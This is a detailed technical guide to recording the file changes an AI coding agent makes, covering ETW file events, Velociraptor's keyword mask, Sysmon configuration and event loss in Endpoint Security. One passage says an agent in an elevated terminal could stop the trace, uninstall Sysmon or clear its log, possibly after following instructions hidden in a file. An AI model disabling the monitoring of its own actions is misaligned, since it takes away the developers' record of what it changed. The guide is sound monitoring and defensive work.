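On Windows, a program uses the same kernel request to open an existing file and to create a new one, so the older logger's `Create` event doesn't mean that a file is new. Microsoft's *FileIo_Create class* lists the event's fields, including the path, the thread ID and `CreateOptions`. `CreateOptions` includes the disposition, a value the program sets to choose what happens depending on whether the file already exists.

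| Disposition | If the file exists | If it doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| `FILE_SUPERSEDE` (0) | Replace it | Create it |
| `FILE_OPEN` (1) | Open it | Fail |
| `FILE_CREATE` (2) | Fail | Create it |
| `FILE_OPEN_IF` (3) | Open it | Create it |
| `FILE_OVERWRITE` (4) | Open and empty it | Fail |
| `FILE_OVERWRITE_IF` (5) | Open and empty it | Create it |

A script that saves its output with the `FILE_OVERWRITE_IF` disposition can erase a file's earlier content when it opens the file, before it writes anything. If the script then stopped, a recorder that tracks only write events would miss the erasure. The same disposition is harmless if the file didn't already exist. The newer provider has a separate `CreateNewFile` event for new files, which makes the two cases easier to distinguish.

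The `Create` event has no field for the type of access the program requested. Endpoint Security shows whether a process opened a file for reading or writing, but a recorder using ETW has to wait for a write or another change.

### The file events

This table shows the main events for a change record. The event numbers for the older logger come from Microsoft's *FileIo class*, and those for the newer provider come from its manifest.

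| What happened | Older logger | Kernel-File | How the event identifies the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process opened or created a file | 64 | `Create` (12) | Path and file object |
| A process created a new file | No separate event | `CreateNewFile` (30) | Path and file object |
| A process wrote to a file | 68 | `Write` (16) | File object and file key |
| A process set a file's length, times or other properties | 69 | `SetInformation` (17) | File object and file key |
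| A process asked to delete a file | 70 | `SetDelete` (18) | File object and file key |
| Same, with the path | None | `DeletePath` (26) | Path, file object and file key |
| A process asked to rename a file | 71 | `Rename` (19) | File object and file key |
| Same, with the new path | None | `RenamePath` (27) | Path, file object and file key |
| The last handle closed | 65 | `Cleanup` (13) | File object and file key |
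| The kernel freed the file object | 66 | `Close` (14) | File object and file key |
| An operation finished | 76 | `OperationEnd` (24) | No file, only the request it belongs to |

Each time a program opens a file, the kernel creates a file object to record that opening. A file key identifies the file itself while Windows has it in use. If the agent and the developer's editor both open `server.js`, they get different file objects but the same file key.

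Microsoft notes that the older logger records file operations when they begin, so an event alone doesn't prove that the operation succeeded. For example, Windows often blocks the deletion of a file that another program has open, so the log could list a deletion that never happened. The end-of-operation event contains the result, and a recorder can match it to the original event by the I/O request address, which appears in both.

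A successful delete request marks the file for deletion, and the file traditionally disappears only when the last handle to it closes. A program can also open a file with an option that tells Windows to delete it on closing. Developers should test how each method appears in the trace, and the recorder should check whether the path still exists when recording ends.

A write event includes the write's position in the file and its length in bytes, which Endpoint Security omits. A recorder could use these to report that process 9184 wrote 310 bytes at the start of `server.js`. But ETW's file events don't include the bytes themselves or the file's earlier content, so the recorder needs other sources for both, as on macOS.

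When a program changes a memory-mapped file, Windows later writes the changed memory to disk from its own System process. Even if the trace contains that write, the process ID in the event's header won't identify the program that made the change.

### From a number to a path

A write event has no path, so the recorder has to keep a table that links each file object to its path. These four events show how the table works. The file objects are shortened, and `shop` stands for the full path of the project folder.

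| Event | File object | Path in the event | What the recorder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Create` | `0xA2C0` | `shop\server.js` | Adds `0xA2C0` → `shop\server.js` |
| `Write` | `0xA2C0` | None | Looks up `0xA2C0` and records a write to `shop\server.js` |
| `Close` | `0xA2C0` | None | Removes the entry |
| `Create` | `0xA2C0` | `shop\notes.txt` | Adds `0xA2C0` → `shop\notes.txt` |

The number is the file object's address in kernel memory, which Windows can reuse after it frees the object. If the recorder missed both the `Close` event and the next `Create` event, it would record later writes to `notes.txt` as writes to `server.js`. A wrong path is worse than a missing one because readers are unlikely to question it.

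The recorder should keep the entry until `Close`, not just until `Cleanup`, since Windows may still write cached data after the last handle closes. Microsoft's .NET library for ETW keeps a similar table and fills in the path automatically. But according to an answer on a programming forum, the library removes names on cleanup and delete events before the developer's own code receives those events. The library's path could therefore be blank for a deletion, when the recorder needs it most.

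The paths also need converting. Microsoft's *FileIo_V1_Name class* documents an early version of the name events, which give the full path without the drive letter. Current traces typically show paths that start with a volume name such as `\Device\HarddiskVolume3`, and the recorder has to query Windows for that volume's drive letter.

The path in a `Create` event may also lead through a junction. The recorder should resolve the path as soon as it can, because a cleanup script may delete the junction.

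### Files that were already open

The table has no entry for a file that a process opened before the trace session started. If a development server has had `server.log` open since the morning and the recorder starts in the afternoon, the trace will contain the server's writes but not the file's path.

Rundown events can supply missing paths. ETW adds these events to a trace to list things that already exist, so that a consumer can interpret the other events. When a trace session ends, the older kernel logger lists every file that is still open, with its key and name. A recorder that saves the trace to a file can read this list first, then go back and fill in the paths. The list won't include a file that was open at the start but closed before the end.

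For a recorder that works in real time, a list at the end comes too late. Sebastian couldn't find a way to get one at the start but suggested this workaround:

1. Start the main trace session, so that Windows begins to collect file events.
2. Start another short trace session with the older logger's `DiskFileIO` and `DiskIO` flags.
3. Stop the short session after two seconds. This produces the rundown events, from which the program builds a table of file keys and paths.
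4. Begin to read the main session, and add a new entry for each `Create` event.

As with FSEvents snapshots, the main session has to start first so that nothing falls between the two steps.

Sebastian's test code looks up the file key before the file object but never removes old keys. If Windows reuses a key from the rundown list for another file, the code finds the old path and never checks the file object. A recorder should remove an entry when the file is no longer in use and mark a path as uncertain if it comes only from the rundown.

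Rundown events can link a file key to a name, such as `0xD410` to `server.log`, but they don't show what a process wrote to the file before the trace began. This is usually a minor gap for an agent recorder, because it can start before the agent, and the agent's processes will then open most of their files during the trace.

### Why a rename may show only the old path

Renames in the older logger often cause confusion. Pellared, a developer using Microsoft's .NET library, wanted both the old and new paths of a renamed file but found only the old one in the `FileIORename` event.

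The path in that event probably comes from the library's table. The kernel logs the rename as it begins, while the table still links the file key to the old path, so the library displays `package.json.tmp` instead of the new name, `package.json`.

Another developer, Ahmed Osama, replied with a workaround. After a rename, the program waits for a `FileIOFSControl` event with the same file key and takes the new name from it. That event reports a file system control request, not the rename itself. It shows the new name presumably because the library has updated its table by then.

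This may work for a simple monitoring tool, but it isn't reliable enough for a change record. If no control request follows a rename, the new name would never be recorded. The sample code also saves only the new filename, not the folder, so moving `config.json` to another folder would look like no change. It never removes completed renames from its list, so if the agent renames the same file twice, the code may attach the second new name to the first rename.

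The newer provider reports the new path in a `RenamePath` event (ID 27). The recorder looks up the old path in its table, pairs it with the new one, and then updates the table so that it doesn't attribute later writes through the same file object to the old name. If the agent renames a folder, the recorder also has to update the path of every open file under it.

Neither rename event shows whether another file already existed at the new path. Endpoint Security includes the replaced file in its rename message, but an ETW recorder needs a list of the project's files from before the agent started. If `package.json` was on that list or appeared in an earlier event, the recorder can report that the rename replaced it. As on macOS, such a replacement usually means that a program saved the file safely.

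### What Velociraptor's file mask selects

Velociraptor is an open-source tool that security teams use to investigate and monitor computers. It collects data through ready-made queries called artifacts. One of these, *Windows.ETW.KernelFile*, follows the Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File provider with the keyword mask `0x1490`. This mask leaves out several kinds of change, so an agent recorder that used the artifact as is would miss them.

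As Microsoft's *Defining Keywords Used to Classify Types of Events* explains, a manifest must define each keyword as a number with exactly one bit set. That makes a combined mask easy to take apart:

`0x1490` = `0x1000` + `0x400` + `0x80` + `0x10`

The table compares these four bits with the full list of keywords in the provider's manifest. Each name there starts with `KERNEL_FILE_KEYWORD_`.

| Bit | Value | Keyword | In `0x1490`? | Main events |
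|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `0x10` | `FILENAME` | Yes | `NameCreate`, `NameDelete` |
| 5 | `0x20` | `FILEIO` | No | `SetInformation`, `SetDelete`, `Rename`, `Cleanup`, `Close` |
| 6 | `0x40` | `OP_END` | No | `OperationEnd` |
| 7 | `0x80` | `CREATE` | Yes | `Create` |
| 8 | `0x100` | `READ` | No | `Read` |
| 9 | `0x200` | `WRITE` | No | `Write` |
| 10 | `0x400` | `DELETE_PATH` | Yes | `DeletePath` |
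| 11 | `0x800` | `RENAME_SETLINK_PATH` | No | `RenamePath`, `SetLinkPath` |
| 12 | `0x1000` | `CREATE_NEW_FILE` | Yes | `CreateNewFile` |

A comment in the artifact lists only three keywords, `FILENAME`, `CREATE` and `DELETE_PATH`. The fourth bit is `CREATE_NEW_FILE`.

The mask's most serious omission for a change record is `WRITE`. If an agent edits `server.js` in place, the artifact can show that a process opened the file, but the event would look much the same if the process had only read it. The mask also leaves out renames, new hard links and changes to a file's length or other properties. Without `OP_END`, the artifact can't show whether an operation succeeded.

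The artifact's menu doesn't match its mask either. The artifact displays `Rename` and `RenamePath` events by default, but the mask contains neither of their keywords, so those events shouldn't arrive. The mask does select `DeletePath`, but the query discards it because its event ID, 26, isn't in the query's list. `NameDelete` remains as a sign of deletion, but it contains a name that has gone out of use, and a recorder's developer should test exactly when Windows logs it.

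These choices make more sense given the artifact's older name, `Windows.ETW.FileCreation`. A security team looking for newly planted malware may not need every write. For each file event, the artifact also looks up the process and the chain of programs that launched it, which is useful for an agent recorder. It first holds events for three seconds, presumably to give Velociraptor time to add new processes to its own list.

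A recorder that wants everything except the `READ` category can use `0x1ef0`, the sum of the other eight values. `FILEIO` is a broad category, so this mask may still bring in reads and folder listings. The controller can filter those out by event ID. An administrator can try it with `logman`, a command-line controller that comes with Windows:

```bat
logman create trace agent-changes -o C:\Traces\agent.etl -ets
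logman update agent-changes -p Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Process 0x10 -ets
logman update agent-changes -p Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File 0x1ef0 -ets
```

The folder `C:\Traces` must already exist. After the agent finishes, `logman stop agent-changes -ets` ends the trace session. Event Viewer can open the trace file, and another built-in tool, `tracerpt`, can convert it to XML. Like `eslogger` on macOS, the trace session records activity from the whole computer.

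### Who may start a trace session or read it live

According to Microsoft's *Controlling Event Tracing Sessions*, administrators with elevated rights, members of the Performance Log Users group and three built-in service accounts can control ETW trace sessions by default. To get elevated rights, an administrator has to start the program with "Run as administrator" and accept the prompt.

In 2020, Geoff Chappell, an independent analyst of Windows internals, examined the default permissions in detail for versions up to Windows 10 1803. The table shows how they apply to a recorder.

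| Account or group | Start an ordinary trace session | Read events live | Use the older kernel logger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated administrators and the SYSTEM account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LOCAL SERVICE and NETWORK SERVICE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance Log Users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance Monitor Users | No | No | No |
| Other users | No | No | No |

If an administrator adds a developer to the Performance Log Users group, the developer can start trace sessions, enable providers and read events live without elevated rights, but may still need permission to create the log file in the chosen folder. The group suits developers who want to measure their own programs' performance, because any program can publish its own events through ETW.

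Tracing kernel events requires more privileges because they cover the whole computer. They can include every user's file paths and command lines, much like the events a system-wide Endpoint Security client receives. Windows therefore limits the NT Kernel Logger to administrators, SYSTEM and two of its own diagnostic services. Since Windows 8, the same restriction has applied to other system loggers.

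The access rights a program needs to use the newer kernel providers vary, because each provider can have its own access list that overrides the default. Velociraptor's makers write that a program can attach to Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File only if it runs as SYSTEM, which is stricter than Chappell's default table. A recorder's developer should test this on the versions of Windows the tool supports. If running the recorder as an elevated program is not enough, an administrator can install it as a service that runs as SYSTEM.

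Unlike an Endpoint Security recorder, which needs an entitlement from Apple, an ETW recorder doesn't need approval from Microsoft or any other company. A developer with administrator rights on a Windows PC can change an open-source recorder, compile it and run it the same day.

Developers without administrator rights are worse off on Windows than on macOS 27, where they may be able to run an Apple-approved recorder that covers only its own descendant processes. ETW has private trace sessions, but these receive events only from providers in the same process, so they can't follow the shells and tools that an agent starts.

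It is also safer to run the recorder elevated and the agent in an ordinary terminal. An agent in an elevated terminal could stop the trace session with one `logman` command or remove a provider from it, by mistake or because it followed instructions hidden in a file.

### The provider reserved for anti-malware programs

Administrator rights don't give access to every provider. *Peeling Back the Mask* (2025) explains that Microsoft-Windows-Threat-Intelligence sends events only to specially protected anti-malware processes. Windows calls this protection Protected Process Light (PPL), and it prevents even an administrator's ordinary programs from tampering with the process.

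To get it, a security company must apply to Microsoft, prove its identity, sign legal documents and supply a driver that loads early when Windows starts, according to *Event Tracing for Windows (ETW)*, a set of security notes that quotes Elastic. This is closer to Apple's approval process, and few makers of small agent recorders would want to go through it.

Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File is the relevant Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) provider for recording the files that an agent creates, alters, renames or deletes. According to Elastic's Uhlmann and Bousseaden, another ETW provider gives security companies nearly immediate reports of the few system calls that matter most for security. Those reports help detect malware that interferes with other programs' memory, for example, but they aren't needed to record an agent's file changes.

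## What Sysmon adds and leaves out

A recorder that uses ETW has to work out many file paths from internal numbers and keep its own table of processes. Sysmon does this work and writes the results to the Windows event log. It can also keep a copy of each file that a process deletes, which none of the other three sources does. But it has no event for editing a file in place or renaming one, so a Sysmon log is not a complete record of changes.

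### A driver, a service and a log

Sysmon's driver observes activity in the kernel, and its service writes the events to the log. Russinovich and Garnier (2024), who created Sysmon, explain in their manual, *Sysmon v15.15*, that the driver loads early in startup and captures activity that the service logs once it is running. Once installed, Sysmon starts whenever Windows does, so nobody has to remember to start recording before running the agent.

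Sysmon writes its events to its own channel, or section of the event log, called `Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon/Operational`. An administrator can change who may read it. The comments in SwiftOnSecurity's *sysmon-config* (2021), a widely used configuration, include a command that lets one of Windows' service accounts read the channel.

| | Raw ETW trace | Sysmon |
|---|---|---|
| When recording starts | When a program starts a trace session | When Windows starts |
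| How a file event identifies the file | Often only by a file object or key | By its path |
| How it identifies the process | Process ID | Process ID, GUID and program path |
| How to select events | Keywords for each provider | Rules about fields such as the path |
| Writes and file renames | Yes | No |
| Where the events go | A trace file or a live consumer | The event log, which can overwrite old entries |

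Sysmon is also harder to stop because its service has run as a protected process since version 15.0 (Mihaiuc, 2023, *Sysmon v15.0, Autoruns v14.1, and Process Monitor v3.95*). An agent in an elevated terminal could still uninstall Sysmon, change its configuration or clear the log. Sysmon logs the start or stop of its service as event 4 and a configuration change as event 16, and filters can't exclude either event.

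### The version built into Windows

For more than a decade, Sysmon was a separate download from Microsoft's Sysinternals tools. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that Sysmon would become part of Windows. JamesEpp, a commenter on the announcement, thought the word "native" oversold the change, because administrators who had scripts to download Sysmon would need scripts to enable it.

Testers first got the built-in version on February 3, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7733 (Dev Channel)* (2026). General release began on February 24 with an optional update. The update applies to all editions of Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2, but new features reach PCs gradually, according to Microsoft's *February 24, 2026—KB5077241 (OS Builds 26200.7922 and 26100.7922) Preview* (2026). The March security update, which installs automatically, then included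 the February update's other changes, according to Microsoft. Its notes don't name Sysmon, but Windows Latest (2026) confirms that the update contains it.

The built-in version of Sysmon is off by default. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* also lists Windows Server 2025 as supported and says that Windows Update now keeps the built-in version current. On Windows 10, developers still have to download Sysmon separately.

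The built-in version translates each event's text into the PC's display language. The underlying XML stays the same in every language, so a recorder should read the XML.

### Turning it on

Enabling Sysmon requires administrator rights. The steps combine the February update notes with Microsoft's *Enable and configure Sysmon in Windows*:

1. In PowerShell, opened as administrator, run `Get-Service sysmon*`. Any result means that a copy of Sysmon is already installed.
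2. If it is the separate download, uninstall it with `sysmon -u`, because the two versions can't run on the same PC.
3. Run `Dism /Online /Enable-Feature /FeatureName:Sysmon` to add the feature to Windows.
4. Run `sysmon -i C:\Tools\agent.xml` to install the service and driver with a configuration file.

The second step requires permission on a company laptop, since the existing copy probably belongs to the security team. Microsoft's example keeps the configuration in `C:\Sysmon`, but Sysmon also saves copies of deleted files there by default, so another folder is safer.

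A PC has only one active Sysmon configuration, and applying a new one with `sysmon -c` replaces it without a restart. An agent recorder that uses Sysmon therefore has to share its rules with everyone else who relies on the log, whereas two ETW recorders can each run their own trace session.

### The events that matter

Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* describes the event types in the built-in version. These are the most relevant to an agent's work:

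| Event ID | What happened | Use in a change record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A process started | Builds the process tree |
| 5 | A process ended | Shows what is still running after the agent exits |
| 11 | A process created or overwrote a file | Records new files and some edits |
| 2 | A process changed a file's creation time | Records a change to metadata |
| 12, 13, 14 | A process created, deleted, set or renamed a registry entry | Records changed settings and programs that start automatically |
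| 15 | A process created a named stream in a file | Records data attached to a file |
| 3 | A process made a network connection | Not needed |
| 23 | A process deleted a file, and Sysmon kept a copy | Records the deletion and saves earlier content |
| 26 | A process deleted a file | Records the deletion only |

Event 1 has more detail than the newer ETW provider's `ProcessStart`. Detection Wiki's *Microsoft-Windows-Sysmon* lists its fields, which include the working folder, a hash of the program file and the command lines of both the process and its parent. If an agent's shell runs `node build.js`, the event shows which script `node` is running, even if the process ends a moment later. As on macOS, a recorder should remove any passwords from the command lines.

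Sysmon logs event 11 when a file is created or overwritten, but the event doesn't show which happened. It does include the file's creation time. An old date suggests that the file already existed, but Windows sometimes gives a recreated file the creation time of the one it replaced.

Event 2 is less suspicious than it sounds. Attackers backdate files to hide them, but unpacking an archive can also change creation times.

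Event 13 is the most useful event for registry changes because it can contain the new value. Russinovich and Garnier document this only for two numeric types, but the registry entry that starts a program at login is text. Developers building a recorder should therefore test whether the event shows the program's path. The event doesn't include the previous value, so it isn't enough to undo a change.

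A named stream, or alternate data stream, is data stored under a file's name but separate from its main content. Browsers attach one called `Zone.Identifier` to downloads, much as macOS attaches its quarantine attribute. Sysmon's Event 15 includes the stream's contents and a hash of the main file, so it can show that a tool the agent installed came from the internet.

### Why a GUID joins events better than a process ID

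Sysmon gives every process a `ProcessGuid`, an identifier that stays unique even when Windows reuses the process ID. File, registry and network events include the GUID of the process responsible. Event 1 also includes `ParentProcessGuid`, which links the process to its parent. These two shortened events, with invented values and a simplified layout, show `node` starting and then creating a file.

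```json
{
  "EventID": 1,
  "UtcTime": "2026-12-05 10:14:02.118",
  "ProcessGuid": "{5c1e72d0-e3ea-6b13-4f01-000000001a00}",
  "ProcessId": 9184,
  "Image": "C:\\Program Files\\nodejs\\node.exe",
  "CommandLine": "node build.js",
  "CurrentDirectory": "C:\\Users\\ana\\shop\\",
  "ParentProcessGuid": "{5c1e72d0-e38f-6b13-3d01-000000001a00}"
}
{
  "EventID": 11,
  "UtcTime": "2026-12-05 10:14:03.406",
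  "ProcessGuid": "{5c1e72d0-e3ea-6b13-4f01-000000001a00}",
  "ProcessId": 9184,
  "TargetFilename": "C:\\Users\\ana\\shop\\dist\\app.js"
}
```

The matching GUIDs show that `node build.js` created `app.js`. If Windows later reuses process ID 9184 for the developer's editor, the editor's events have a different GUID, so the recorder doesn't need to compare start and end times. Sysmon builds the GUID partly from the process's start time, so it isn't random, as Logpoint's *Sysmon & Alerts* points out.

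Event 1 also contains a `LogonGuid`, which identifies the user's Windows login, not an agent session. The agent and the developer's editor normally share it.

### Rules for a project folder

Sysmon's configuration file contains filters for each event type. With an `include` filter, Sysmon logs only events that match the filter's rules, and with an `exclude` filter, it logs all events of that type except those that match. An empty `exclude` filter therefore makes Sysmon log every event of that type, and an empty `include` filter makes it log none. If an event matches both an `include` and an `exclude` filter, Sysmon does not log it.

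This example covers a project folder and two common places where programs register to start automatically:

```xml
<Sysmon schemaversion="4.90">
  <HashAlgorithms>SHA256</HashAlgorithms>
  <EventFiltering>
    <ProcessCreate onmatch="exclude" />
    <ProcessTerminate onmatch="exclude" />
    <FileCreate onmatch="include">
      <TargetFilename condition="begin with">C:\Users\ana\shop\</TargetFilename>
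      <TargetFilename condition="contains">\Programs\Startup\</TargetFilename>
    </FileCreate>
    <RegistryEvent onmatch="include">
      <TargetObject condition="contains">\CurrentVersion\Run</TargetObject>
    </RegistryEvent>
    <FileDeleteDetected onmatch="include">
      <TargetFilename condition="begin with">C:\Users\ana\</TargetFilename>
    </FileDeleteDetected>
    <FileDeleteDetected onmatch="exclude">
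      <TargetFilename condition="contains">\AppData\</TargetFilename>
    </FileDeleteDetected>
  </EventFiltering>
</Sysmon>
```

The first two filters log every process start and exit, since one missing process can break the chain of parent processes leading back to the agent. `FileCreate` has two rules for the same field, and Sysmon logs an event that matches either. The registry rule matches both `Run`, whose programs start at every login, and `RunOnce`, whose programs start only at the next login. Services and scheduled tasks can also start programs automatically and would need their own rules.

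The deletion filter covers Ana's whole user folder because a command with the wrong path can delete files far outside the project. It excludes `AppData`, where browsers and other programs constantly delete temporary files.

Sysmon's filter rules can select a program, such as `node.exe`, but not the process tree of one agent, so Sysmon also logs any copy of `node.exe` that the user runs outside the agent.

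### Why a security team's configuration isn't enough

Many company PCs may already run Sysmon with rules designed to find malware. These rules are poorly suited to recording what an agent changes, because its ordinary edits look like the harmless activity that security teams want to filter out.

*Sysmon event IDs* (Audzeyeu, 2026), a guide from the log-collection company NXLog, recommends logging file creation selectively. Its sample rules cover the Startup folder, the user's temporary folder and PowerShell scripts. Under these rules, if an agent created `cart.js`, `README.md` and `deploy.ps1` in Ana's project, Sysmon would log only `deploy.ps1`. Perez, who maintains a community guide to Sysmon, similarly focuses file-creation rules on executable file types and critical system folders.

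File deletions are also likely to be missing. Audzeyeu places both deletion events in the lowest of three tiers, for special situations, and Logpoint's configuration, which builds on SwiftOnSecurity's, leaves them off. Process starts are more likely to be recorded, since Audzeyeu recommends collecting them everywhere. After an accident, an investigator with a log like this may be able to see every command the agent ran but almost none of the files it changed.

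### Changes with no event of their own

As of August 2026, Audzeyeu counted 30 Sysmon event types, numbered 1 to 29 and 255 (Sysmon's own errors). None of them covers writing to an existing file or renaming a file, so no configuration can make Sysmon log those changes. Microsoft's guide to the built-in version mentions file "modification", but the only event it describes under that name is a changed creation time. Event 14 covers renames, but only in the registry.

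Recent updates haven't filled the gap. Version 15.2, released in March 2026, made Sysmon less likely to drop events on a busy PC (Mihaiuc, 2026, *listent for macOS, ZoomIt, Sysmon, DebugView, NotMyFault, Procmon for Linux, and RAMMap*). Version 15.22, released in September, contained only bug fixes (moinmoin, 2026, *Sysinternals*).

How much Sysmon misses depends on how each program saves its files. This table assumes that the configuration logs file creation and deletion everywhere.

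| What the agent's process does | What Sysmon should log |
|---|---|
| Creates `cart.js` | Event 11 for `cart.js` |
| Empties `server.js` as it opens it, then writes a new version | Event 11 for `server.js` |
| Opens `server.js` and changes part of it | Nothing |
| Adds a line to the end of `notes.txt` | Nothing |
| Renames `cart.js` to `basket.js` | Nothing |
| Writes `package.json.tmp` and renames it over `package.json` | Event 11 for `package.json.tmp` |
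| Deletes `old.js` | Event 23 or 26 for `old.js` |
| Changes a file's permissions or adds a hard link | Nothing |

Many tools save small text files by emptying and rewriting them, so event 11 should record many of an agent's edits, but not what changed or how much. Databases and logs more often change in place, and Sysmon would miss those writes.

The log is most misleading for a safe save. It has an entry for the creation of `package.json.tmp` but none naming `package.json`, the file whose content changed. Sysmon's manual doesn't specify whether renaming one file over another counts as deleting the file it replaces, so a recorder's developer should test this. Moving a file to the Recycle Bin is normally a rename too, so a recorder that relies on deletion events would probably miss it.

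### Copies of deleted files

When a process deletes a file that matches the rules, Sysmon logs event 23, `FileDelete`, and saves the file in an archive folder. This is the reason to consider Sysmon even alongside a good ETW recorder. FSEvents and ETW don't save file contents, and an Endpoint Security client would need its own code to do so.

By default, the archive is a folder named `Sysmon` at the top of each volume, so a file from drive D goes to `D:\Sysmon`. The `ArchiveDirectory` setting changes the name. Sysmon names the copies after their hashes, so anyone restoring a file has to use the hash in the event to find the right copy.

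Only Windows' SYSTEM account can open the folder. An administrator can get in by using PsExec, another free Sysinternals tool, to open a command prompt as SYSTEM (`psexec -sid cmd`). This restriction keeps an agent without elevated rights from reading or erasing the copies, but it also means that a developer without administrator rights needs the IT department's help to recover files. The archive may also hold passwords from an `.env` file that someone deleted to get rid of them.

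Microsoft warns that the folder where Sysmon archives deleted files can grow to an "unreasonable size", and Sysmon doesn't limit it. If an agent deletes and rebuilds a 300 MB output folder 20 times in an afternoon, the archive could grow by 6 GB. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Sysmon and File Deletion*, which tested the feature when it first appeared, used a configuration that archived every deleted file and warned against using that configuration on production systems. NVISO's *Enforcing a Sysmon Archive Quota* (2022) describes how to add a size limit with Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), which can run a cleanup whenever the contents of the archive folder change.

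It's easier to archive less in the first place. These filters keep deleted project files but ignore the libraries that `npm install` can download again:

```xml
<FileDelete onmatch="include">
  <TargetFilename condition="begin with">C:\Users\ana\shop\</TargetFilename>
</FileDelete>
<FileDelete onmatch="exclude">
  <TargetFilename condition="contains">\node_modules\</TargetFilename>
</FileDelete>
```

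An archive like this could have saved the files deleted in the junction accident if its rules had covered the real folders. It wouldn't have helped if the script had overwritten the files, because event 23 preserves content only on deletion. For example, if an agent replaces `server.js` with a broken version, the original isn't archived.

### Sysmon as a change record

Sysmon is the most convenient source on Windows for processes and deletions. It records full command lines, links each event to the right process, and can save deleted files without custom code. A developer with administrator rights can set it up in a few minutes.

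Sysmon misses too many edits and renames to be the only record of what a coding agent changed. The agent may have changed `server.js` even if the file doesn't appear in the log.

A better design runs Sysmon together with an ETW trace of Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File. The trace provides the writes and renames, and Sysmon provides the command lines and the copies of deleted files. The recorder can match events from the two sources by process ID and time, using Sysmon's process start and end events to tell which process had an ID at a given time. On a company laptop where the security team controls the Sysmon configuration, the recorder may get only process events from Sysmon and should take all its file events from the trace.

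## Lost and out-of-order events

A recorder can miss changes even when it subscribes to all the right events. Each source holds events in a queue or buffer of limited size until the recorder reads them. If events arrive faster than the recorder reads them, the queue or buffer fills up and the operating system discards some events.

FSEvents answers such a loss with its rescan flags. The other three sources reveal losses in different ways and with very different precision.

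### Sequence numbers in Endpoint Security

Apple gives every ES message two counters, `seq_num` and `global_seq_num`. `seq_num` counts the messages of one event type, and `global_seq_num` counts messages of all types. Each client has its own set of both. When the kernel drops an event, the counters still advance, so the next message shows a gap:

dropped events = new number − (last number + 1)

If the last write event had `seq_num` 1041 and the next has 1050, the kernel dropped 1050 − 1042 = 8 write events, numbered 1042 to 1049.

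The recorder can detect a loss sooner with the global counter, because it doesn't have to wait for another event of the same type. In this invented example, the last `UNLINK` event before the loss had `seq_num` 61.

| Message received | `seq_num` | `global_seq_num` | What the recorder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `WRITE` | 1041 | 5200 | Nothing is missing |
| `CLOSE` | 388 | 5201 | Nothing is missing |
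| `WRITE` | 1050 | 5213 | 11 events are missing, and 8 were writes |
| `UNLINK` | 65 | 5214 | The other 3 were deletions |

The times of messages 5201 and 5213 also show when the loss happened. If no other deletion had followed, the recorder could have detected only that three events of some other type were missing.

The counters don't identify processes, so the eight missing writes may have come from the developer's browser if the client is system-wide. With a descendants client, they came from the agent's process tree or the recorder itself, and the gap almost certainly affects the change record.

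The kernel can drop NOTIFY events as well as AUTH events. A developer asked about this in *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, and also asked what a client should do about a gap in the events. A recorder that finds a gap should save its size and time, then compare the project folder with the snapshot it took at the start to find changes that have no matching event.

A dropped AUTH event can do more damage, because macOS may deny the operation. Developers on Apple's forum cite documentation that this happens when the queue is full and the client has chosen to deny operations if it misses a deadline. An overloaded recorder that used this setting while copying files before deletion could therefore make the agent's commands fail.

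### Whether a client should ever fall behind

In *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product*, Apple support engineer Kevin Elliott guessed that normal use produces 100 to 1,000 file opens a second, and expected that a process trying to disrupt a recorder could easily reach 10,000 or more. Neither figure was measured. A coding agent rarely tries to overload anything, but a large build can open files much faster than a person working in an editor.

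The developer in that thread planned to detect lost events and report them to the user. Elliott objected that falling behind at all is a design fault, which the developer should fix. A client that subscribes to everything and does nothing with the messages receives roughly one message per monitored operation, and receiving a message takes much less work than the system call that caused it. Elliott suspects that the rest of the Mac would start to fail from the load before such a client fell behind. By this reasoning, a client loses events because of the work it does with each message.

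In its 2020 talk, Apple treated drops as a more ordinary problem. It advised developers on what to do if their clients had high drop rates, and announced that macOS 11 would reduce them. Developers of recorders should follow Elliott's advice and aim for zero drops, but the recorder should still check the counters because doing so adds almost no overhead.

An afternoon's trial with a coding agent won't show whether the recorder can keep up. Elliott says normal use rarely produces enough load to stress a client, and recommends test tools that push it until it breaks. For an agent recorder, this could be a script that creates, renames and deletes 100,000 small files from several processes at once. The developer knows how many changes the script made, so they can easily measure any shortfall in the record.

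### Keeping the handler fast

Slow work in the handler delays every later message, so hashing a 200 MB file there, for example, could fill the queue. The handler should do little more than check the counters and pass the message on:

```c
^(es_client_t *c, const es_message_t *message) {
    check_sequence(message);
    es_retain_message(message);
    dispatch_async(work_queue, ^{
        save_event(message);
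        es_release_message(message);
    });
}
```

`check_sequence` and `save_event` are placeholders for the recorder's own code. ES normally frees a message when the handler returns, so the recorder calls `es_retain_message` to keep it until another thread has saved it. `work_queue` should be a serial queue, which handles one item at a time. Otherwise, the recorder may save events in the wrong order.

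This moves any backlog from the ES queue into the recorder's own memory. If the recorder discards messages to save memory, or crashes before writing them to disk, the ES counters won't show the loss. The recorder has to keep its own count of the messages it discards.

A recorder can also create several clients and divide the event types among them. Each client has its own queue and handler, so two clients can process messages at the same time. It makes sense to put fork, exec and exit events on one client and file events on another, so that a burst of writes can't crowd out a fork event. Losing a fork event could disconnect a whole branch of the process tree from the agent. Apple limits the number of clients, and a program that reaches the limit gets the error `ES_NEW_CLIENT_RESULT_ERR_TOO_MANY_CLIENTS`.

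Subscribing to fewer event types also helps. A recorder that subscribes to `CREATE`, `WRITE`, `CLOSE` and the other events that report changes does not need the frequent `OPEN` event.

### What muting costs

Muting reduces the load before messages reach the queue. For example, Apple suggests muting Spotlight's indexing processes if a client doesn't need their events. This is safe for an agent recorder because Spotlight isn't part of the agent's process tree. Muting a process by its audit token usually adds less overhead than muting by path, and a long list of muted paths can slow the system down. ES removes a muted process from its mute list when the process exits.

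Muting a program is risky if the agent might also run it. If a recorder mutes all events from `/usr/bin/git` because the developer's editor runs Git every few seconds, it also misses the agent's `git checkout`, which can replace hundreds of files.

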